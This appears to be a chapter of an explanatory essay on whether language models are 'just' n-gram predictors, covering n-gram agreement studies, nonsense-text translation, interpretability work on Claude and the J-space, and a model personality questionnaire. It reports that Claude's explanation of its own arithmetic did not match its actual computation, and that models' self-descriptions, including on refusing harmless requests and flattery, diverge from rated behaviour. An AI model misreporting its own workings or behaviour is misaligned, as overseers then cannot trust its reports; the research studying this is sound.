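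### How often simple rules match a language model

Researchers can measure whether the two kinds of program make similar predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, did so for small transformers whose training text he could count in full. One had 160 million parameters and learned from the 480 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Another had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

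His rules extend the ordinary count formula. For each recent token, a rule can keep it, drop it, or accept any token in its place. For the context "the tired dog", keeping every token means counting what follows "the tired dog" in the training text. Dropping "tired" means counting what follows "the dog". Accepting any token in the middle means combining the counts for "the tired dog", "the brown dog", "the furry dog" and so on. This last option is a crude way to allow for words that make little difference to what comes next.

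Nguyen counts 378 different rules for contexts of up to seven tokens. This seems to be a mistake, since the method that gives his 233 rules for six tokens gives 610 for seven. The results don't depend on this count.

For every token in a set of new texts, he compared the transformer's probabilities with those of all the rules and picked the rule that came closest. He checked whether that rule and the transformer gave the highest probability to the same next token, which he calls top-1 agreement. For comparison, he also used plain back-off, a single rule fixed in advance.

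| Rules available, with up to seven tokens of context | Agreement on TinyStories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Back-off only | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best choice of context length | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, and rules may drop tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, and rules may accept any token in a position | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The 79% and 68% in the bottom row are the figures in the paper's abstract. Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer, so these figures are not the accuracy of an n-gram model, though they are easy to misread that way. With many rules to choose from, one can usually find a rule afterwards that comes close. Only the first row, with agreement of 57% and 44%, describes a program that one could have run beforehand.

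He took some care to keep the choice of rules from being meaningless. If there were a rule for every word in the vocabulary that predicted that word with certainty, one of them would always agree with the transformer's favourite. So he also measured how far apart the full sets of probabilities were, using the distance

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|,

which is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. When he chose rules by this distance, the average on TinyStories fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. The richer rules really do fit better, but even the best of them leave about 27% of the probability in the wrong place, and on Wikipedia about 39%.

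He also calls his result "descriptive" rather than "explanatory". In one story, the transformer's most likely next word after "Roxy loved to" was "play", although the story continued with "climb". The closest rule, which matched a full stop, then any word, then "loved to", also predicted "play". This rule describes the transformer's prediction well, but the method doesn't explain why it fitted there and a different rule fitted a few words later. An explanation would let us name the right rule in advance.

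Agreement on single tokens can also make two programs seem more alike than they are, because some words are easy for any method to predict. Almost any predictor will put "time" after "Once upon a". Small differences also add up over a longer text, so two programs that often agree on the next word can still write very different pages. If agreement at each token were independent, programs that agree 79% of the time would agree on ten tokens in a row only about 9% of the time, and programs that agree 57% of the time would do so about 0.4% of the time. The real figures may be higher, because easy words probably come in runs.

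In the experiments, the transformers' predictions moved closer to the simple rules early in training. Later they moved away from rules with four tokens or fewer, while still getting closer to those with six or seven. So a short-context n-gram model describes a transformer better partway through training than at the end.

Nguyen also trained the same network five times on the same stories in different orders. Where the five versions agreed, a simple rule usually fitted them all well, even in rare contexts. No single rule could fit all five where they disagreed, and he suggests treating much of that variation as noise.

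In another run he trained a larger network on the stories for too long, and it began to memorise them. Its predictions from short contexts then got worse, even on the stories it was memorising. An n-gram program could store more long sequences without losing any short ones, because it keeps separate counts for each length, whereas the network uses the same weights for short and long contexts.

All of these models are tiny by current standards. Agreement barely changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but even GPT-3 is far larger than that. Nguyen thinks the leading models clearly go well beyond n-gram rules. His example is a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, which a model could not answer by literally matching a few words of training text.

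Infini-gram, a system by Liu and colleagues from the same year, avoids the problem of choosing a rule after the fact. As Nguyen describes it, infini-gram always finds the longest match for the context anywhere in the training data and uses what followed it. In the four-sentence example, the longest match is the five words "a dog slept on the". They occur only once, followed by "sofa", so infini-gram would predict "sofa" with certainty.

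Removing the limit on length helps only if the training data contain long matches. On Nguyen's Wikipedia text, agreement between back-off and the transformer was 43.9% with both four and seven tokens of context, presumably because longer matches were rare. Liu and colleagues used about a trillion tokens, over two hundred times as many, so they would have found far more long matches. But matches for a text that nobody has written before will still run out at some point.

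### Reading text without its words

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most nouns, verbs and other content words in texts with made-up strings, always using the same string for the same word. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "in", and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed". The result resembles Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", but Carroll built some of his nonsense words from real words that give clues to their meaning, and the made-up strings contain no such clues.

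In one passage from an unpublished text, the sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" stood for "He dragged a second chair". On its own, the nonsense sentence could mean almost anything a man might do to an object. Given the rest of the passage, which was also in nonsense, a language model translated the sentence as "He dragged a spare chair".

The researchers also used an American football report on the day ESPN posted it, so it could not have been in the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the topic and much of the detail. It correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into 88 receptions for 884 yards, and worked out that a team was offering the player a one-year deal for $12 million. The numbers had been left in the text, which presumably helped a great deal. But the model named the wrong teams and got the writer's point backwards. The writer had warned that the player was mediocre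 for seven years before his one excellent season, and the translation turned this into praise for his "steady growth".

Restoring one word to a nonsense version of a forum post about Dutch breakfast bacon helped OpenAI's o3 recover much more of the original meaning. Without the word, o3 interpreted the text as being about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe to eat. When the researchers put back "Netherlands", o3 produced a post about whether a Dutch smoked meat is safe to eat uncooked, which is very close to the original except that the meat was beef instead of pork.

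These selected examples show that models can sometimes do this, but not how often. The full results were still to come when the paper appeared in January 2026.

An ordinary n-gram model couldn't do the task. With a context of seven tokens, it would predict each word from the end of its own translation, without access to the passage it was supposed to translate. If its context included the nonsense, it would find no counts for "dwushed" and would back off until it was choosing common English words at random.

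A better attempt would use Nguyen's idea of accepting any word in certain positions. A program could search its training text for a passage with the same small words in the same positions, whatever the other words are. This should work for famous texts. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas found that models recognise "Jabberwocky" even when nearly every distinctive word is replaced with BLANK, and a search for "and the _ _ did _ and _ in the", with any word accepted in each gap, might well find the poem too.

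Memory may also have helped with a harder example, a passage about conflicts between American federal and state law. With every content word blanked out, Gemini 3 Pro recovered the legal principle and named Massachusetts, the state in the original. Nothing left in the text pointed to Massachusetts, so the model probably drew on its training data, either this passage or another account of a similar case. But it wrote about cigarette warnings, while the original was about hearing aid labels, so it didn't simply reproduce the text.

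The football report is a better test because no stored passage has the same structure from beginning to end. A program could try to match it in short pieces, but to combine them it would have to identify football as the topic that best fits the numbers, use that to interpret the part about money, and translate each nonsense word the same way throughout. Counts of exact words contain very little of the information needed to do this. Adding "Netherlands" to the forum post helped because o3 could connect a country with its food and with a worry about raw meat, and few texts are likely to contain that combination in the same words. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas report no n-gram program for comparison, so it isn't known how well the best one would do.

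GPT-4 had failed at a similar task when Kambhampati's group renamed the blocks and actions in its planning problems. The difference may be partly that the newer models are better, but the tasks also differ. A translation can be roughly right, and it helps if the passage resembles texts in the training data, whereas a plan has to be exactly right, and a general resemblance to other plans doesn't help with the order of the moves. Kambhampati could therefore accept the nonsense-text results and call them a very impressive case of approximate retrieval. But "retrieval" would then include working out the meaning of words that weren't in the training data, which is very different from looking up counts.

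### Similar words and abstract patterns

Much of what language models add is a measure of similarity between words, which n-gram models lack. According to *Language Models Model Language*, this measure came in two steps. First, programs learned a list of numbers for each word by predicting it from the words around it, so words used in similar ways ended up with similar lists. Each word still had the same list in every sentence. Second, language models adjusted each word's numbers to the text around it, so "bank" can have different numbers in a sentence about a river and one about a loan.

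Such a network doesn't need labels to learn which words are alike. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas cite the cognitive scientist Jeff Elman, who showed in 1990 that a small network trained to predict the next word learned to distinguish nouns from verbs and subjects from objects. A table of counts doesn't contain these categories.

They explain the nonsense-text results with a theory of language by the linguist Adele Goldberg. In her view, people learn a large collection of patterns, from very specific to very general. "Kick the bucket" is a fixed phrase, and an n-gram model can store it. "Jog her memory" and "jog Bill's memory" share a pattern with a gap in it. Counts that leave the gap open can list the words that have filled it, but they can't show which new words would fit. "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "He baked her a muffin" share only the word "a". Their common pattern consists of roles,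 such as who gives and who receives, and a program needs categories of words to represent it.

"Pattern matching" can refer to any of these. People who say that a language model is "just" matching patterns often have the fixed phrases in mind, but reading the nonsense texts requires something much closer to the roles. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that human thinking is mostly pattern matching too. Their evidence is that adults who can define an even number still often mistake 798 for an odd one. Their conclusion that the models do something very human when they read nonsense is less convincing, since they also say that people seem to be worse at it than the models are. Two systems can both match patterns and still differ in which patterns they have learned and how they use them.

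### "Just next-token prediction"

N-gram models and newly pretrained language models do have the same objective, but reinforcement learning changes it. Suppose that in the training text, people answer a certain trick question wrongly 80% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model copies these proportions, so pretraining pushes it towards giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. In reinforcement learning, training instead raises the expected reward

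Σ P(y | x) R(y),

where x is the question, y is a possible response and R(y) is its reward. If the right answer earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is simply the probability of the right answer. Training now pushes that probability towards 1, however rare the answer was in the text.

An n-gram model's probabilities estimate how often people continue a text in a certain way. After reinforcement learning, a language model's probabilities no longer estimate this. The model is still a Markov chain, but it is more accurate to say that it chooses the next token than that it predicts it.

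This weakens part of Kambhampati's argument. He wrote in 2024 that nothing in the training of language models suggests they can reason in a principled way, but rewarding correct solutions at least favours whatever computation leads to them. He did address a related case, arguing that extra training on planning problems only turns planning into retrieval. That may be true of a model that succeeds only on problems like the ones it practised. If it also solves much longer problems, or problems with a different structure, its success is retrieval only in a very broad sense. He also recommended pairing a language model with an outside program that checks its plans. Developers who reward answers that a program has checked are using a similar checker during training.

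Even before reinforcement learning, the difficulty of a language model's task depends on the text it has to predict. A program needs only a short memory to predict the next word after "Once upon a", but to predict the digits after "48,317 multiplied by 90,226 is", it has to multiply, unless it has seen that exact calculation. The term "next-token prediction" covers both tasks, so it describes the form of the output but gives little idea of what a program must be able to do to get it right.

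Scott Alexander warns in Astral Codex Ten against inferring a model's computation from its training objective, and he draws a parallel with the brain. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but later does sums by adding, without thinking about the teacher. Alexander says a language model that learned mathematics by predicting tokens may likewise simply be doing mathematics.

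He supports this with Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction because a line break is a token. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line with a geometric arrangement of numbers in about six dimensions, which it rotates to compare the position with the line's length. The phrase "next-token predictor" does not suggest a mechanism like this.

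Alexander's comparison with the brain is less well supported than the rest of his argument. Predictive coding is a theory, and he admits that the parallel with language models is close but inexact and that his account of how children learn to add is simplified. But his warning about training objectives doesn't depend on the parallel.

The parallel does matter to anyone who thinks that being a predictor rules out thought. The blog post *not just anything* remarks that if "it's just guessing which word comes next" is a fair dismissal of a language model, it may be a fair dismissal of the post's author too. A critic could reply that people predict what they see, hear and feel, while a language model learns mostly from text. That is a reasonable point, but it concerns what each predicts and no longer relies on dismissing the model as "just" a predictor.

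Language models still keep some habits from their training. Alexander's own comparison of training with evolution suggests this, since evolution has left most people interested in sex. The early ChatGPT showed such a habit when it got the question about steel and feathers wrong. Someone who knew only that the model had learned by predicting text could have guessed that it might get an altered version of a familiar trick question wrong, but not that it could write a program or translate a paragraph of nonsense.

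## What is known of the computations inside language models

Comparing a language model's predictions with those of n-gram rules can show how often the two agree, but not how the model makes its predictions. To learn that, researchers have to study the numbers inside the network. They can record all of these numbers, which nobody can do for the activity of a human brain, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

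### Reading, naming and changing activations

A network's weights are the same for every text, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, depend on that text. Researchers can read information out of the activations by fitting a probe, a simple formula that predicts some property of the text from them. If a probe correctly predicts whether a new text is in French or Spanish, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) could read the word "Spanish" out of a model's activations whenever it processed a Spanish passage, but the word affected only some of the model's answers.

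Researchers also look for features, patterns of activation that accompany a recognisable concept. Most single neurons, the network's smallest units, respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rebuild the activations from a large set of parts, using only a few at a time. They then read the texts in which a part is active and name it, for example "Texas". The name is a human judgement, and the part may also be active in texts that don't fit the name.

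Researchers intervene on a feature to test whether the model uses it. They weaken the feature, strengthen it or swap it for another, then check whether the output changes as expected. A large enough disturbance will disrupt any computation, so a specific change in the output is better evidence than a drop in accuracy.

### A small network that adds on a circle

One of the best-understood cases is a single-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained only on modular addition, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). In modular addition, sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. Here the clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 20 comes after 19. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

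The trained network places each number a on a circle, representing it by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. With k = 1, each step around the circle is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7. Adding the angles gives 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the position of 7.

The network has only the sines and cosines, so it combines them with an identity from trigonometry:

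cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

In the example, the first product is about 0.332 and the second about −0.593, so the result is 0.925, the cosine of 22.3 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of

cos(w(a + b − c))

over several values of w. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

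A single value of w would not separate the answers well. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The main network in the study used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, an answer that is off by one scores about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. The formulas cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations that should have matched them. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the five key frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

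The model's method also works on the 70% of pairs left out of training, which a stored table of the training pairs could not answer. It differs from the method taught in school because it has no columns and no carrying. Nobody programmed it; training only rewarded correct answers and penalized large weights.

The same network did memorise at first. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been developing alongside the memorised answers, and that test accuracy jumped when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised part. Testing the network only on the training pairs would not have revealed this change, because its scores on them stayed perfect.

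Later work limits what can be concluded from this case. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the trigonometric method elegant but specific to modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites research in which networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same task. The case proves that training can produce a general method that no one designed, but researchers have to look inside a language model to find out whether it contains such methods.

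### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million features replace many of the original neurons, then traced how the features influence one another between the prompt and the answer. Because the replacement is imperfect, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the real model.

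For 36 + 59, the trace has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other finds the last digit by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace of its computation did not contain this schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but learned to add through the gradual adjustment of its weights. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence of the method it used.

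The last-digit path contains a memorised table, as school addition does. But the model also uses the table when it has not been asked to add. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for "6 plus 9" helped to predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The model had therefore learned more than how to complete written sums.

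### Two-step recall and rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The trace contained both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

To test the two-step route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features found from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still named Dallas. However, the direct connections also contributed to "Austin", so a correct answer isn't enough to tell how much of it came from reasoning and how much from association.

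The same research found that the model settles on candidate rhymes before it starts a line. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time.

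The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The tool may have missed them in the other poems, or the model may not always choose the rhyme in advance.

### How much the methods leave unexplained

These examples are all successes. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. They call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it can't explain why the model draws on one earlier word rather than another. According to Anthropic, it takes a few hours of human work to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words.

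For the prompts that researchers cannot explain, models might use the same kinds of mechanism in a more tangled form, or they might combine many small associations that no simple diagram could represent. In the second case, the published examples would make language models look more orderly than they are, because a two-step chain is easier to recognise and label than a thousand weak influences.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined the neurons that matter most when several open language models do arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, and then raise the probability of the answers that fit. The paper found that an unordered collection of such rules explained most of the models' accuracy. It concluded that the models neither apply a general algorithm nor simply memorise answers,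 and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. If one rule favours answers from 90 to 99 and another favours answers ending in 5, only 95 fits both. Claude's two paths for 36 + 59 can be described in the same way, so the findings described as "parallel paths" and a "bag of heuristics" are more similar than those terms suggest.

This approach needs far more rules as the numbers get longer. Placing the sum of two two-digit numbers within a band of ten takes about 20 bands. Two ten-digit numbers would take about two billion, while someone adding column by column would still need only 200 memorised cases. A model that relied on bands alone would fail on long numbers unless it wrote out the steps.

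In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a method related to the circular one in Nanda's small network. This account may be compatible with the one based on narrow rules, because a neuron that responds to a repeating pattern on the helix could look like a narrow rule when studied on its own. Although arithmetic is one of the most closely studied abilities of language models, researchers still disagree about whether to call the models' method an algorithm.

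### Words that the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argued that language models have a small set of representations that they can report, hold in mind and reason with, while most of their processing happens outside this set. The team tested recent Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the words that the activations in a given layer make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. Let h be the list of activations in that layer and h_final the list in the last layer, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. The lens uses

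J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

which measures how a small change in each number in h affects each number in h_final. The researchers averaged this over a thousand prompts, so that the lens would pick out what an activation generally leads the model to say rather than its effect in one particular text. For each layer and each position in the text, the lens gives a ranked list of words. The team calls the part of the activations that a few of these words can account for the J-space.

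For example, the answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" depends on the word "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer matching the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

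The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it had much of the influence on these answers. The team measured the model's full representation of each unspoken word and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger outside part changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the swapped concept from re-entering the J-space.

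Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space contents across many layers reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but the model could still classify reviews as positive or negative and pick answers out of a text.

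Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive removal of the J-space "automatic" and the others "flexible". The terms fit the Spanish example well, but the team also suggests that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. It would then be true by definition that automatic tasks survive its removal. The claim is informative only if someone can sort the tasks beforehand, and the researchers say they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will be automatic or flexible.

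The lens has other limits. It covers only concepts named by a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. Swaps also often fail. When the team swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, the model gave the answer that fit the replacement in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

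### Replies from outside Anthropic

Anthropic invited several experts to respond and published their replies together. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These reproductions matter because outsiders can't examine Claude's activations.

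The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run in the brain at once without our being aware of them. We become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of these processes can read. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call the discovery of the J-space a landmark, but also list differences between language models and the brain. People can hold about three or four things in working memory, while the J-space has about 25 active words at a time. The brain sustains a thought with loops of activity, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token.

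Their support carries some weight, since they know the theory as well as anyone. But they have an interest in seeing it confirmed, and they suggested experiments to the Anthropic team while it was revising the report. They disclose that one of them used Claude to help with the first draft of their reply.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, which a model can report and use flexibly, but they are not yet convinced that these form a single unified stream. Separate mechanisms with little influence on each other might make some representations available because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for stories. The Jacobian lens would find both kinds, because it selects any representation that makes a word more likely.

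This objection especially weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer of the network amplifies the directions the lens identifies up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and they treat this as a sign of broadcasting. But these directions are selected for their influence on the output, so one would expect them to have large effects inside the network too. The experiments with unspoken words are better evidence, because the definition of the lens doesn't guarantee that "spider" will be an intermediate step in producing "8".

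### Comparing the findings with n-grams and interpolation

"N-gram model" does not accurately describe how a language model computes its output in the cases that researchers have explained. An n-gram model's table of counts for the sentence about Dallas has no entry for Texas that someone could replace with California. It also has no entries shared by the same question in English, French and Chinese. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in these three languages, 20 of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual were active in all three.

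Some mechanisms do fit the n-gram description better. Claude has a direct association between Dallas and Austin, and some attention heads compute n-gram statistics from the prompt. Most predictions of ordinary text also remained intact when researchers removed the strongest J-space contents. This means that the two-step chains are not typical of everything the model does, but those predictions are not necessarily n-gram lookups, because a lot of sophisticated processing may happen outside the J-space.

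"Interpolation" is a better description, at least in some senses of the word. The small network's test pairs are scattered among its training pairs, so one could say that it fills the gaps between them. But the 113 symbols it was given had no order, so a new pair could not be "between" others until training had arranged the numbers on circles. If DeLong calls this kernel smoothing, then finding the kernel was nearly all of the work. Chollet's version of interpolation fits more naturally, since a circle is a simple example of the curved surfaces that he thinks networks learn.

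His account also predicts that the network should fail on any of the 113 symbols missing from its training data, because it would not have learned where that symbol belongs on the circle. The method works for any pair of familiar numbers but not for pairs that include an unfamiliar one, so "it only interpolates" and "it learned an algorithm" can both be reasonable descriptions of the same network.

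The findings about Claude count against one simple version of the interpolation claim, in which the model blends the answers to similar questions. Swapping a single intermediate concept made Claude answer "Sacramento" to a prompt about Dallas, which blending the answers for Dallas and Oakland would not do. The findings don't settle whether Claude interpolates.

### What circuits can say about IQ and school level

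Nothing inside a single model corresponds to an IQ or a school level. Even a complete diagram of how Claude adds would not show how its score on a matrix test compares with the human average, because that comparison depends on the people in the norm sample.

Interventions can still help show what a test score leaves out. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space contents from Sonnet 4.5, its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU barely changed, but it lost almost all of its ability to answer two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Anyone who assigned school levels based on MMLU would give both versions of the model the same one, although a teacher would not expect two students with such similar exam results to differ in this way.

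Removing the J-space contents hurt performance on GSM8K math word problems much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps do work the J-space would otherwise have to do. If they are right, scores obtained with and without written reasoning measure somewhat different computations, even on the same questions.

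### "Planning" and "global workspace"

Interpretability researchers also borrow words freely from the study of people. They have found "planning" and a "global workspace" in language models, and use both as technical terms. Whether a borrowed word is justified depends on what it means and which experiments test that meaning.

In a modest sense, a system plans if it represents a later outcome, uses that representation to choose the steps leading up to it, and chooses different steps when the outcome changes. The rhyme experiments tested all three conditions. A representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and influenced the words in the middle, and suppressing it led to a different line. The word "plans" is therefore justified for those poems. It doesn't imply that the model wants the outcome, since a car's navigation system also plans in this sense.

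"Plan" means much more when people use it about each other. Someone who plans a holiday can usually explain the plan, change it when a flight is cancelled and remember it next week. Choosing a rhyme about ten words ahead doesn't show that a model can do any of this, or that it can solve Kambhampati's block-stacking problems, which require a series of moves in the right order. A report that language models plan and another that they can't may both be correct, because they are about different abilities.

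"Global workspace" comes from a specific theory, so it is possible to check the word against the theory's requirements. Butlin and colleagues list four.

| What the theory requires | What Gurnee and colleagues found in language models |
|---|---|
| Specialised modules that work in parallel | No evidence of clearly separate modules |
| A workspace with limited capacity | About 25 active words at a time, but only about six unrelated words from a list |
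| Broadcasting of its contents to all the modules | Later layers amplify the contents, and some attention heads copy them to later positions in the text |
| Selection that depends on what is already in the workspace | A new topic displaces the old one, but the mechanism is unknown |

The match is partial, and the first requirement also affects the third, because nothing can be broadcast to all the modules if there are no modules. Gurnee and colleagues accept most of this. They claim that the J-space does many of the same jobs as the workspace in the theory, but not that language models share the brain's architecture. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the term, although "privileged set of representations" would describe the best-supported finding with less risk of misunderstanding.

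That risk is considerable, because global workspace theory is about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache think being conscious of something consists in having it in the workspace, so on their view the finding is evidence of some degree of consciousness. Others distinguish access to information from experience, and Butlin's group remains highly uncertain whether language models have any experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this. Someone who sees only the phrase "global workspace" in a headline won't know which of these claims is meant.

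Summaries for the public can also overstate experimental results. Anthropic writes that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when it could not use its J-space. In the experiments, the model's scores fell on tasks such as two-step questions, translation and writing sonnets, and stayed about the same on others. "Higher-order cognitive functions" comes from human psychology and suggests losses that nobody tested, such as poorer everyday judgement.

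When the researchers asked Claude to describe its stream of consciousness, it normally used the language of thoughts and feelings. With part of the J-space removed, it wrote more mechanically. As a control, they also asked it to describe what a person feels on opening a letter from someone they have not heard from in years, and those descriptions became mechanical too. The J-space therefore seems to supply the language of experience whoever the text is about, so the change in Claude's descriptions of itself is not evidence that it had been reporting its own experiences.

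## Replacement descriptions and the limits of the critique

Butlin and colleagues could check whether the term "global workspace" applies because the theory behind it has a list of requirements. Most comparisons with language models have no such list, but they rely on the same kind of argument. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives its form: B has some feature, A is similar to B in the relevant ways, so A has the feature too. In its example, governments regulate cigarettes, AI resembles cigarettes in that it might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI. The argument is only as strong as the claim that the two are similar in the relevant ways, which people often leave unstated.

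A comparison is useful if it specifies which property the two things share, leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong, and has a stated limit. "GPT-4 is a smart high schooler" meets none of these conditions. A more useful comparison is "GPT-4 has memorised the answers to old coding problems, like a student before an exam, so it will fail on new ones from the same site", because it specifies the shared property, leads to a testable prediction, and applies only to those problems. Critics of the four descriptions have proposed replacing them with new tests, a new unit and new images, and these should meet the same standard.

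### Asking models about themselves

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to build tests for AI instead of reusing human ones. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, from June 2026, the independent researcher Juan Manuel Contreras built a personality questionnaire for language models. He started from twelve kinds of behaviour that vary between models, such as flattering the user, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested explanations. For each, he wrote 20 agree-or-disagree statements and 5 multiple-choice scenarios, 300 items in all. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

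A factor analysis of the statements found five traits. They were almost the same in both halves of the data and did not match the traits in a standard human personality test. The questionnaire was good by the usual internal checks.

Contreras then examined the models' behavior. Each model responded five times to 20 ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses on the same five traits. Three language models also rated the responses, except those from their own developer's models. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

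| Trait | What a high score means | Self-description and human ratings | Judge models and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

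The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. Noise in the ratings lowers such correlations, but values of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, where people and judge models largely agreed about which models were cautious, but the models' own answers had no clear relation to either set of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was higher for verbosity, but with 25 models its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and how wordy models called themselves had a correlation of only 0.12 with how many words they wrote.

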